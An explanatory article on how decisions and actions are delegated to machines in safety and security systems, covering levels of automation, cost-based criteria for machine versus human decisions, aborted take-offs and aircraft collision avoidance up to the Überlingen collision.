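# Handing Decisions and Actions to Machines in Security and Safety Systems

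## What is handed over when a machine decides and acts

Many systems that protect people and property choose a response and carry it out, rather than only raising an alarm. Sprinklers release water over a fire. Cars brake before the driver has reacted, some airliners manoeuvre themselves to avoid a collision, and security software disconnects a computer from its network when the computer's behaviour resembles an intrusion. The study of how people and machines divide such work is called human-automation interaction, and it grew out of aviation psychology. In an early landmark of the field, a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues compared what people do better with what machines do better. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Fitts's group already saw that such a comparison would need a research programme to supply the data on human performance.

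The discussion below focuses on two functions, deciding and acting. Deciding means choosing a response after a person or machine has assessed the situation, and acting means carrying out that response. A machine does not need to deliberate to decide, since a fixed rule that selects one output over another is enough. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to perform a function while a person or organisation remains answerable for it.

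Safety is protection against accidents, and security is protection against people who intend harm. The same equipment often serves both. In many buildings, the fire alarm releases the electric locks on the exits so that nobody is trapped. This is a sound safety rule because fires do not adapt to it, but a thief can exploit it by holding a lit match under a smoke detector, which may unlock the back door. Engineers can estimate from past records how often smoke comes from a fire and how often from a kitchen. But an adversary looks for an input that produces the wrong response and then supplies it, so a good record against accidents is weak evidence of how a system will perform against attack.

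### Four stages from danger to response

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the standard account of what a machine can take over. It distinguishes four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate one heavily and another only slightly.

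In a warehouse where each aisle has open water nozzles fed by a valve, a watchman with no automation walks the aisles, smells smoke, judges whether it comes from a fire or a forklift's exhaust, decides to flood the aisle, and turns the valve by hand. Smoke and heat sensors wired to a panel in his office automate only the first stage, because he still has to interpret the readings. If the panel also compares the sensors and shows "fire, aisle 6" when two neighbouring ones pass a threshold, it takes over the analysis. It takes over the decision when it selects a response, such as flooding only aisle 6. A motor on the valve automates the last stage. The owner could install only the motor, in which case the watchman would still smell, judge and choose, then press a button.

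The most common kind of fire sprinkler needs no control panel. A small glass bulb filled with liquid holds the nozzle shut, and at a set temperature, often 68 degrees Celsius, the bulb bursts and the water flows. The bulb handles all the sensing, judging, choosing and acting. No one approves the release, and no alert goes out unless the installer has added a switch that detects flowing water. Machines that decide and act long predate computers, since sprinklers that open by heat alone date from the nineteenth century.

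A designer can automate the stages separately, but they still affect one another. Lecture slides from NASA reduce the four stages to two, assessing the situation and deciding what to do, and illustrate them with air traffic. At a low level of automation, the cockpit display shows all nearby aircraft, while at a high level it shows only the one likely to be the greatest threat. A pilot with the second display still makes every decision, but that is of little use if the software has filtered out the most dangerous aircraft. The watchman who must approve flooding aisle 6 has the same problem, because he knows only what the panel shows about the aisle.

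Automating a stage also creates work. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and that it can require new coordination. They therefore make the effect on human performance their first criterion for choosing what to automate, ahead of the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) likewise concludes from earlier experiments that operators cannot forget a fully automated task, because they must still monitor it.

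### Ten levels, and where authority changes hands

Designers long treated the allocation of a task as a choice between a person and a machine, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes. The best-known scale of intermediate steps comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed the remote control of vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. Divers were already working near their depth limit and no robot could do the job unaided, so the practical question was how to mix human and computer control. Sheridan and Verplank's answer included a list of ten levels. Later authors mostly use the wording from 2000, which the following table paraphrases and applies to the warehouse.

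| Level | What the machine does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The watchman chooses a response and turns the valve |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The panel lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The panel lists two: flood aisle 6, or send someone to look |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The panel recommends flooding aisle 6 |
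| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The valve opens when the watchman presses "confirm" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The valve opens after 30 seconds unless he presses "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The valve opens and a message reaches the watchman |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The valve opens; a log is there for anyone who looks |
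| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The panel sends a message only if the fire outlasts the water |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No message and no stop button |

Up to level 4, the machine may strongly influence what the watchman does, but it cannot open the valve. If he ignores the panel, no water reaches the aisle. At level 5, the machine can open the valve, but only with his permission. If he is asleep or at the far end of the site, the valve stays closed and the fire keeps burning.

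At level 6 his absence has the opposite result, because the machine acts unless he objects. The choice between levels 5 and 6 therefore determines whether, when nobody answers, the system risks letting a fire burn or flooding an aisle where there is no fire. The length of the delay also matters. If the watchman needs two minutes to reach the aisle and see for himself, he can use a 30-second veto period only by guessing, and in practice the system runs at level 7. The two levels also differ in how an intruder can exploit them. Cutting the line between the panel and the watchman disables a level 5 system completely. At level 6 the same cut removes the veto, so every alarm the intruder can fake floods an aisle.

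From level 7 upward, nobody can prevent the action. A person can only stop it early or repair its effects, so the usefulness of the machine's report depends on how reversible the action is. An administrator who learns that software has wrongly suspended an employee's account can restore it in minutes, but the watchman who shuts off the water can't undo the damage it has already done to the stock.

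Levels 8 to 10 differ mainly in what the person gets to know, and add hardly any authority to act. The list therefore measures several things in turn: how many options the person sees, whose consent the action needs, and who hears about it. The step from 5 to 6 measures a different quantity from the step from 8 to 9. Sheridan, the list's first author, did not claim otherwise. He remarked in 2000, with some surprise, that readers had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected.

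### In, on and out of the loop

Military and AI policy often uses a shorter vocabulary that sorts systems by the person's position. Someone who approves each action is in the loop, which corresponds to level 5 (at levels 1 to 4 the person also performs the action). Someone who watches and can stop actions is on the loop, as at level 6. Someone who learns of actions afterwards or never is out of the loop. At level 7 the person may be on or out of the loop, depending on whether the message arrives in time to stop the action. Flooding an aisle takes minutes, so a watchman who gets the message at once can still cut it short, but an airbag finishes inflating before anyone could read a message about it.

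These definitions concern authority, but the same words are also used in two other senses. Control engineers use "loop" for the continuous cycle of sensing and correcting, as when a driver sees the car drift and turns the wheel. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) points out that supervising an automated system already takes a person out of this direct control loop, even if that person can retake the wheel at any moment. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley uses "out of the loop" to mean that a person no longer knows what is going on. Her "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information and be able to take over. A watchman who has a working stop button but has not looked at the panel for three hours is on the loop by his authority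 and out of it in Endsley's sense. Whether the intermediate levels keep people more aware has to be tested by experiment.

A system can also change a person's role during operation. In most cars, the driver switches the automation on with a button. De Winter and colleagues explain that advanced emergency braking activates by itself when time is short and overrides the driver. The machine then decides who is in charge before it acts. Other designs make this decision based on the phase of the task or the person's physical state, for example by returning a distracted driver to manual driving.

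### Operative, strategic and moral autonomy

The ten levels deal with one response at a time and do not cover who set the purpose it serves. In *Benefits and Limits of Autonomous Systems in Public Security*, the German philosopher of technology Christoph Hubig (2020) includes purposes by separating operative, strategic and moral autonomy. He calls for a sharper line between operative and strategic autonomy, and holds that moral autonomy should remain a human responsibility.

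The terms are easiest to understand through the older distinction between choosing means and choosing goals. On that reading, a patrol robot in a railway station has operative autonomy if it picks its own route while looking for abandoned luggage. A system that can switch the robots from looking for luggage to following a particular passenger has strategic autonomy, because it ranks one goal above another. Moral autonomy is the capacity to judge whether to accept such goals and rules at all, for instance whether the police should follow people on the kind of evidence such a system uses.

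In security work, it is easy to mistake a choice between goals for a choice of means, which is a good reason to distinguish them more clearly. A hospital may instruct its software to limit the damage from intrusions and treat everything after that as a question of means. If the software then disconnects the computers on a ward, it has in effect put containing the intruder above keeping the ward running, and quite possibly nobody at the hospital knew they had delegated that choice between goals.

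Writers on military ethics have reached a similar division. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems* reports that the field came to regard building human ethics into a machine as unfeasible, partly because of its complexity. The field therefore turned to separating low-level autonomy, which the machine may have, from high-level autonomy, so that human operators can apply their own ethics to the operation as a whole. How well this works depends on the kind of machine. Older deterministic systems behaved predictably as long as their designers had mastered perception and overall complexity, and anyone could trace an action back to a rule and its author. Hubig argues that some types of machine learning turn the system into a black box, making it hard to establish whose action it was.

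Whoever hands a task to a machine remains answerable for it, even if the machine is fully traceable. Being answerable means owing others an explanation and bearing the consequences if the explanation is poor. When a security firm gives a task to a guard, the guard becomes answerable as well, having accepted the duty and being liable to dismissal or legal action for neglecting it. A machine accepts no duty, so the firm gains no second answerable party by using one. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn writes in *Roboterethik* that people can delegate decisions to machines, but that machines bear no moral responsibility for them because they lack free will, intention and knowledge, among other conditions.

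One identifiable person may not always bear full responsibility. Misselhorn allows that autonomous systems can leave a gap in which neither the programmer nor the user is fully responsible. Hubig expects the same problem with legal controls such as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Whoever monitors such decisions will have to deal with complex networks of responsibility, so Hubig concludes that a new legal framework is needed.

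### What a single ladder leaves out

Critics have faulted the ten levels for decades, often for assuming that one number can describe how a person and a machine work together. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and robots, object that the levels leave out interdependence. People and machines seldom split a job into pieces that each can finish alone. The watchman needs to know why the panel has singled out aisle 6, and the panel's analysis will be wrong unless someone enters that a welding crew is working there today. A level assigned to the valve records neither dependency. If a designer raises the level without attending to these dependencies, the machine may become more independent while protection gets worse.

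Some driving cases do not fit on the ladder at all. Sheridan and Verplank themselves distinguished trading control, where person and computer do the same task at different times, from sharing it, where they work on it together. Some cars now apply a guiding force to the steering wheel while the driver steers, so both act at every moment and neither approves or vetoes the other. De Winter and colleagues observe that if the same car also keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead automatically, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. They also mention military aircraft so unstable that they cannot fly without rapid computer corrections. It would be odd to ask how much of that control the pilot has given up, because no pilot could ever have exercised it.

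The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raises a different objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that the ladder leads designers to believe more automation always means less human control, and that the Society of Automotive Engineers repeated the mistake in its six levels for self-driving cars. He proposes separate scales for automation and human control. A surgical robot can rank high on both, because it lets the surgeon make more precise incisions in places that are hard to reach. Piano playing involves high control and little automation, and a land mine has little of either. Airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons combine high automation with low control because they leave no time for anyone to intervene, so Shneiderman wants them designed extremely carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use.

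In Shneiderman's scheme, both excessive automation and excessive human control are dangerous. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the software, so pilots had no training in overriding it. He also approves of some devices that override human commands, such as the interlock that blocks reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

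The two lines of criticism disagree about the machine's role. Johnson's work treats the machine as a partner in a joint activity. Shneiderman cites that work to reject it, arguing that computers are not teammates and should support what people do. Critics on both sides complain that the ladder makes autonomy itself look like the goal. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took a similar view in 2012, calling the levels attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development.

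Specialists in human factors have also questioned the ladder as a predictive tool. David Kaber opened a journal's special issue on the subject by listing such doubts, and the summary in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* includes the complaint that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed with Kaber, writing that models based on how individuals process information may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that teamwork and trust probably matter as well. Wickens (2017) defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He combines stage and level into a single "degree of automation" and argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

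Much of the dispute depends on what "control" means. If it means getting the result one wants, Shneiderman is right, and the surgeon's robot increases control and automation together. If it means being able to prevent a particular action, a driver has no control over an airbag, and Shneiderman's own chart puts airbags where the ladder would. The trade-off he attacks is therefore false of systems as a whole but often true of single actions under time pressure. The ladder remains useful for single actions because it shows where authority lies, distinguishing actions that need someone's consent, actions that go ahead unless someone vetoes them, and actions that nobody can stop. Anyone who has to write down what a machine may do needs that distinction. Kaber's complaint is accurate, but meeting it would require the levels to also show who must answer for the outcome. That is a separate question,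 because the person who must answer for the flooded stock need not be the person allowed to stop the valve.

The ladder is therefore best used to set a level for each kind of action and each stage, rather than a single grade for the whole system. The warehouse system might handle sensing and analysis without human involvement, require approval before flooding an aisle, and call the fire brigade without approval.

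None of these settings ensures that the person who holds a veto can use it well. That ability, called interaction competence, consists of understanding an automated system's state and limits, judging when to rely on it, and intervening correctly in time.

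## Error rates, costs and time: when a machine should decide

A designer has to decide whether the person or the machine should choose the response before asking how well a person can use a veto. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a simple criterion for this choice, which compares expected values, the average results over many cases. Radar engineers make a similar comparison when they use signal detection theory to decide how strong an echo must be to count as an aircraft.

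A miss is a failure to respond to a real danger, and a false alarm is a response when there is none. A guard who stops more visitors at the gate will miss fewer thieves and bother more honest people. Comparing two guards, or a guard and a machine, therefore requires weighing misses against false alarms.

### Comparing expected costs

Suppose a company wants to suspend any account that a thief is using, and either an analyst or a piece of software could judge each login. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of logins that really are a thief's. If whoever judges misses a fraction m of the thieves and suspends a fraction f of the honest users, the average cost per login is

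p · m · C(miss) + (1 − p) · f · C(false alarm).

C(miss) is how much worse it is to overlook a thief than to stop one, and C(false alarm) is how much worse it is to suspend an honest user than to leave the account alone. Because both costs are differences, they already include the benefits of correct decisions, which Sheridan and Parasuraman also count. Writing the formula once for the human (H) and once for the machine (A, for automation) and subtracting shows that the machine should decide when

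p(mH − mA) · C(miss) > (1 − p)(fA − fH) · C(false alarm).

The left side is what the company saves because the machine misses fewer thieves, and the right side is what it loses because the machine suspends more honest users. If the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, the right side is negative and the machine should decide, regardless of the costs. The costs and the base rate matter only when the machine makes fewer errors of one kind and the person makes fewer of the other.

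Suppose one login in 1,000 is a thief's and each missed thief costs the company 10,000 euros. The analyst misses 30% of the thieves and suspends 1% of the honest users, while the software misses 5% of the thieves and suspends 5% of the honest users. By catching more thieves, the software saves 0.001 × 0.25 × 10,000, or 2.50 euros per login. Its extra false alarms cost 0.999 × 0.04, or about 0.04, times the cost of a wrongful suspension. If a wrongful suspension costs 10 euros, because the user rings the help desk and is back at work in minutes, the extra false alarms cost 0.40 euros per login and the software should decide. If it costs 100 euros, because the user loses half a day, they cost 4.00 euros per login and the analyst should decide. The break-even is about 63 euros per wrongful suspension. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, so testing its accuracy is not enough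 to determine which should decide.

### Why most alarms are false

Out of 100,000 such logins, 100 are a thief's, and the software suspends 95 of them. It also suspends 5% of the 99,900 honest users, which is 4,995 people. Only 95 of its 5,090 suspensions, or about 1.9%, hit a thief. Bayes' rule gives the same figure directly:

P(danger, given a response) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

Most people who hear that the software catches 95% of thieves and wrongly suspends 5% of honest users would greatly overestimate the share of suspended users who are thieves. They overlook how many more honest users there are than thieves, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

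Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this arithmetic to software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. It assumes a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that each leave traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, the site's only security officer receives about 100 false alarms a day. Even if the detector never misses an intrusion, about 2% of its alarms are real.

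The false alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At that rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector finds only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that a system's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance far more than its ability to recognise intrusions. In the published tests available in 2000, detectors that flag any unusual behaviour had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some detectors that look for the signatures of known attacks came close to the required rate. Those results are old, but the arithmetic still holds. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more log records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

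Collision warnings in cars have the same difficulty. In Scerbo and Mouloua's collection *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Parasuraman and Hancock analysed a hypothetical warning system that detects 99.2% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of harmless situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, only one warning in six is true. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, only one warning in 50 is true. If the designer then lowers the threshold to detect 99.9% of the dangers, only one warning in 286 is true.

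None of this rules out letting a machine act. In the login example, the software is much the better choice when each false alarm costs 10 euros, even though 98% of its suspensions hit honest users. Axelsson's argument is about alarms that a person has to investigate, where every false one uses up attention and makes the next alarm less believable. When software acts by itself, its false alarms affect the people it acts against, so the choice should depend on how much each wrong action hurts them and whether anyone can undo it.

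*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for a security team: responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting. In the login example above, each signal is 19 times as likely for a thief as for an honest user (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of theft by 19. If the signals are independent, the first brings the probability of theft to 1.9%, the second to about 27%, and the third to 87%. But a thief may finish before the third signal arrives.

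### Every threshold contains a judgement about costs

If software only estimates the chance that a login is a thief's, say at 1.9%, anyone can later check its accuracy by comparing its estimates with what happened. Software that suspends accounts must also determine whether 1.9% is high enough to justify suspension, which depends on the cost of each kind of error and can't be settled from records of past thefts. Suspending the account has a lower expected cost than leaving it alone if 0.019 × C(miss) exceeds 0.981 × C(false alarm). If a miss costs 10,000 euros, a false alarm must cost less than about 190 euros for suspension to be the better choice.

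In a hospital, locking a clerk out of the canteen accounts might cost 10 euros, and locking an intensive-care nurse out of the drug charts might cost 5,000. The same estimate of 1.9% then justifies suspending the clerk's access but not the nurse's. Whoever configured the software has already chosen a cost for losing the charts, perhaps without noticing. A doctor who objects to the software's decision may accept its estimate but think that cost should be higher.

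A plain alarm contains such a judgement too, because someone had to choose the level at which it sounds. Signal detection theory expresses this threshold as a ratio, β: how many times likelier the sensor reading must be if the danger is real than if it is not. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

β = [(1 − p) / p] · [C(false alarm) / C(miss)].

This makes it possible to work backwards from a threshold to how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for that threshold to be right. Parasuraman and Hancock's collision warning, with its 0.5% false alarm rate, has a β of 1.47. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, that setting is right for someone who considers a missed collision about 680 times as bad as a false alarm. For four in five warnings to be true, β must be at least 181. At that setting, the system misses about 7% of dangers instead of under 1%, and it suits someone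 who considers a miss only five or six times as bad as a false alarm.

Hardly anyone would defend that second ratio for car crashes. Parasuraman and Hancock wanted a high threshold for a different reason, which is that people respond slowly or not at all to warnings that are usually false. A false warning today raises the chance that the driver will ignore a true one next month, and the simple formula leaves out this effect. The reason largely disappears when a machine brakes by itself, so a threshold that suits a warning may be quite wrong for an automatic action.

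### What happens when time runs out

Time affects the criterion through the error rates. An analyst who needs five minutes to examine a login will miss every thief who copies the files in two. The analyst's miss rate is then close to 100%, and having the analyst decide is no better than doing nothing. The false-alarm cost below which the software should decide rises from 63 euros to about 190, so the software should now decide even if a wrongful suspension costs 100 euros. At that cost, a much shorter delay can be enough to favor the software, which becomes cheaper once the analyst's miss rate passes 45%, if the analyst's false alarms are unchanged.

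A machine can also warn a person instead of acting itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared a warning with automatic braking for a car whose driver has not reacted to hard braking ahead. The warning prevents a crash only if the computer detects the danger, detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two. If the computer gets each of these right 95% of the time and 80% of drivers respond in time, the warning prevents 72% of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 90%.

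Both designs raise false alarms equally often, but a needless warning annoys the driver, while needless hard braking on an open road may cause a collision from behind. The computer could reduce its false alarms by waiting for more data, but as Inagaki and Sheridan point out, a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Under time pressure, an automatic brake has two advantages. It does not need the driver's reaction time, and it can use that time to become more certain, waiting almost until the last moment at which braking still helps.

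### Inagaki's analysis of aborted take-offs

If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and land again. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which the crew works out before each take-off. Below V1, the aircraft can still stop on the remaining runway. From V1 on, the pilot should continue, since the aircraft can climb away without the failed engine. The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the warning, interpret it, decide, and begin to stop. A burst tyre or a bird strike can also feel similar to an engine failure.

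According to Inagaki's figures in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection, crews abort about one take-off in 3,000, and the aircraft overruns the runway in one abort in 1,000. In 58% of these overruns, the crew had begun the abort above V1. Crews could have avoided 80% of the overruns by continuing the take-off or by using the correct stopping technique.

Inagaki built a probability model to find out whether the pilot or an automated system should decide. In the model, the engine warning may be false, the pilot takes time to react and may misjudge the situation, and wrong or late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. A pilot who can't tell whether the warning is true either trusts it and assumes the engine has failed, or distrusts it and assumes the engine works. Inagaki compared the expected costs for an automated system and for both kinds of pilot.

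| When the warning comes | Who has the lower expected cost |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Depends on the circumstances |
| So close to V1 that only the automated system can begin to stop in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| So close to V1 that neither can begin to stop in time | The automated system |

Inagaki concluded that the authority to stop or continue a takeoff after a warning should shift between the pilot and the automation as the aircraft accelerates. In every phase, a pilot who is unsure whether the warning is correct does better to distrust it and continue than to trust it and stop.

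In the last phase, the machine does better than the pilot only because it always continues the take-off. A pilot may reason that the engine failed before V1 and that the rule therefore calls for stopping, although it is already too late to stop. Inagaki considered it unacceptable for a machine to abort a take-off that the pilot is trying to continue, and under the model the machine never has to do so in this phase.

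A better display could prevent the same mistake. The right response to an "engine failure" message can change from stopping to continuing within a moment, and the pilot has to work out which applies. In the model, a display that shows "Go" makes the pilot as good as the automated system in the last phase, although the machine has then made the decision and the pilot only carries it out. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested the idea experimentally in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*. A "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than the conventional one, but the improved display alone did not make people's decisions as accurate as they could be when authority moved between person and machine.

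Inagaki's mathematical proof holds only under its model's assumptions, but a laboratory experiment gave broadly similar results. Inagaki, Moray and Itoh had thirty students run a simulated heating plant in which pipes could leak or break. In one mode the computer only advised, while in the other it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. Accidents were far less common in the second mode. However, the students were still useful for avoiding unnecessary shutdowns, and they lost less water than the computer when leaks were small and warnings were reliable. The computer did better with severe faults, whether or not its warnings were reliable.

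The experiment also led Inagaki to propose a level of automation between 6 and 7 on the ten-level scale, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it without allowing a veto. This level suits cases where waiting for a veto would take too long but a silent action would confuse the operator.

### When person and machine judge together

So far the comparison has treated the person and the machine as alternatives, but in many systems the machine raises an alert and a person decides whether to act on it (level 5). The table shows how much this can change the result in the login example, assuming that the analyst checks every login the software flags, with the same error rates as before.

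| Per 100,000 logins | Thieves missed | Honest users suspended | Cost per login, false alarm at 10 euros | Cost per login, false alarm at 100 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 30 | 999 | 3.10 | 4.00 |
| Software alone | 5 | 4,995 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| Software flags, analyst approves | about 34 | 50 | 3.35 | 3.40 |

Requiring an analyst's approval is the cheapest arrangement if a false alarm costs 100 euros and the most expensive if it costs 10. Approval prevents nearly all wrongful suspensions, but a thief escapes if either the software or the analyst fails to catch them. Adding a human check is therefore a poor default for dangers where avoiding misses matters most.

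The last row depends on the analyst and the software making unrelated mistakes. If the software flags every thief the analyst would recognise and every user the analyst would wrongly suspend, the pair makes the same decisions as the analyst alone, and the software only saves the analyst work.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled such pairs in general as two noisy channels, the person and the machine, whose errors are partly correlated. They showed that adjusting the machine's threshold to the person's workload can greatly improve the pair's performance. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine alone the best detection and false alarm rates, which is not the best setting for the pair.

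Suppose the analyst has time to check only 1,000 of the 5,090 flagged logins and picks them at random. The analyst will see about 19 of the 95 flagged thieves and recognise 13. If the company raises the software's threshold so that it flags only 0.5% of honest users, software with the same underlying ability to tell thieves from honest users would detect 76 thieves instead of 95. But it would flag fewer than 600 logins in total, so the analyst could check them all and catch about 53 thieves, roughly four times as many as before.

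### How far the inputs can be trusted

The criterion needs a base rate, four error rates and two costs, and in practice most of these are estimates. Dangers are rare, so records contain few of them. Ten thousand logins would include about ten by thieves, and chance could easily make that six or fourteen. At 100 euros per false alarm, the analyst is the better choice if the base rate is 0.001, and the software is better if it is 0.0017. A company with a small sample therefore cannot be sure which is the better choice. Axelsson admits that the probabilities in the intrusion example are subjective and calls for measurements to replace them.

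Accident counts usually reflect what people have already done to prevent accidents. Parasuraman and Hancock took a base rate from a simulation that drew on recordings of 35,689 pairs of vehicles on a motorway in New Mexico. The simulation predicted 173 crashes per million stops by the vehicle in front. But the drivers in the recordings had been braking and keeping their distance, so the data could not show how often danger would arise if the driver did nothing, which is the rate a designer needs when the machine is to take over.

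Error rates also change. Axelsson reports that when the US defence research agency DARPA had several intrusion detectors tested, their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. The designers could hardly have predicted that drop from the tests on familiar attacks, and an adversary will look for inputs that the machine gets wrong. People's error rates change too, with fatigue, workload and their experience of the machine. The 30% in the login example would describe an analyst on an ordinary day but might be badly wrong after a week of false alarms.

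Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge another weakness in the formula for warnings and automatic braking. It multiplies the probability that the computer reads the traffic correctly by the probability that it reads the driver correctly, which is valid only if the two readings fail independently. A single fault can disable both sets of sensors if they share a power supply.

People may also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. The company bears the loss from a missed thief, while the suspended employee bears much of the trouble from a false alarm. Inagaki and Sheridan consider it almost impossible to find one alarm threshold that suits all drivers, because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. They also expect engineers to err on the side of false alarms. In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted a car that braked for them when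 they had failed to. They were less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did and the simulated computer never made a mistake. The drivers evidently disliked being overruled, and a calculation that counts only crashes leaves that out.

Expected value is only one possible criterion, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss others. Expected value is the same for one loss of a million euros as for a million losses of one euro, although the single large loss may ruin the company. The best level of automation can also depend on what the designer measures. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor with a ruptured steam generator tube, as Inagaki recounts. The operators and the automation finished soonest at level 6, where the operators have a limited time to veto, but the operators' mental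 workload was lowest at level 7, where the machine acts and then informs them.

When the inputs are this uncertain, a break-even figure is more useful than a single answer. A company that knows only that a wrongful suspension costs between 10 and 40 euros doesn't need a better estimate, because the whole range is below the break-even of 63 euros. If the range is 10 to 5,000 euros, it probably covers very different accounts, and the company can let the software suspend clerks' accounts while an analyst decides about those of intensive-care nurses.

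## Aircraft collision avoidance: from advising the pilot to flying the manoeuvre

When two airliners are about half a minute from colliding, a machine decides how to avoid the collision. On most aircraft a pilot then flies the manoeuvre, but on some newer aircraft the autopilot does. Because the machine makes the decision in both cases, comparing the two shows what changes when only the action moves from person to machine.

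### How TCAS arrives at an instruction

The machine here is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). The airline industry began work on such a device in 1955, but it became compulsory only after several more accidents. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress required TCAS on many aircraft, and the requirement became worldwide in the early 2000s. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, describes TCAS as a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. It therefore works without any equipment on the ground.

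TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and they reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder has failed. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft carried TCAS, but the business jet's transponder had stopped working and its crew did not know.

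TCAS measures danger in time. It estimates how long the aircraft have until their closest approach from

τ = distance / closing speed,

an idea that the American scientist John Morrel proposed in 1956. Two jets that approach head-on at a combined 960 knots cover 16 nautical miles a minute, so a threshold of 30 seconds corresponds to 8 miles. If one jet is overtaking another by 120 knots, the same threshold corresponds to 1 mile. An alarm at a fixed distance would come too late in one case or too early in the other.

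TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. On this traffic advisory, the pilots should look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they must not manoeuvre in response. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This gives the range of vertical speeds that will keep the aircraft apart, for example by instructing the pilot to climb or level off.

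If both aircraft need an advisory, their systems have to choose opposite directions. The system that detects the threat first picks the direction that best fits the situation and sends the other a restriction such as "do not pass above". The other system then chooses from the remaining options. Occasionally both systems choose the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its advisory, an arbitrary rule that always resolves the conflict. EUROCONTROL calls the term "coordination" somewhat misleading, since each system only transmits its intended action.

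The calculation also assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of g. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses its advisory, the pilot has only two and a half seconds to respond and must use a third of g.

An advisory looks like level 4 on the ten-level scale, a suggestion, but pilots must follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This applies even if they believe they can see the other aircraft and have enough room, because they may be looking at the wrong one, or the other aircraft may be about to follow its own advisory.

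### The collision at Überlingen

Before 2002, the rules were less clear about what pilots should do if TCAS and a controller disagreed. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying dozens of Russian schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller handling that airspace was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

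When the controller noticed the conflict, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS advisory to climb and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Tupolev's crew remarked on the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

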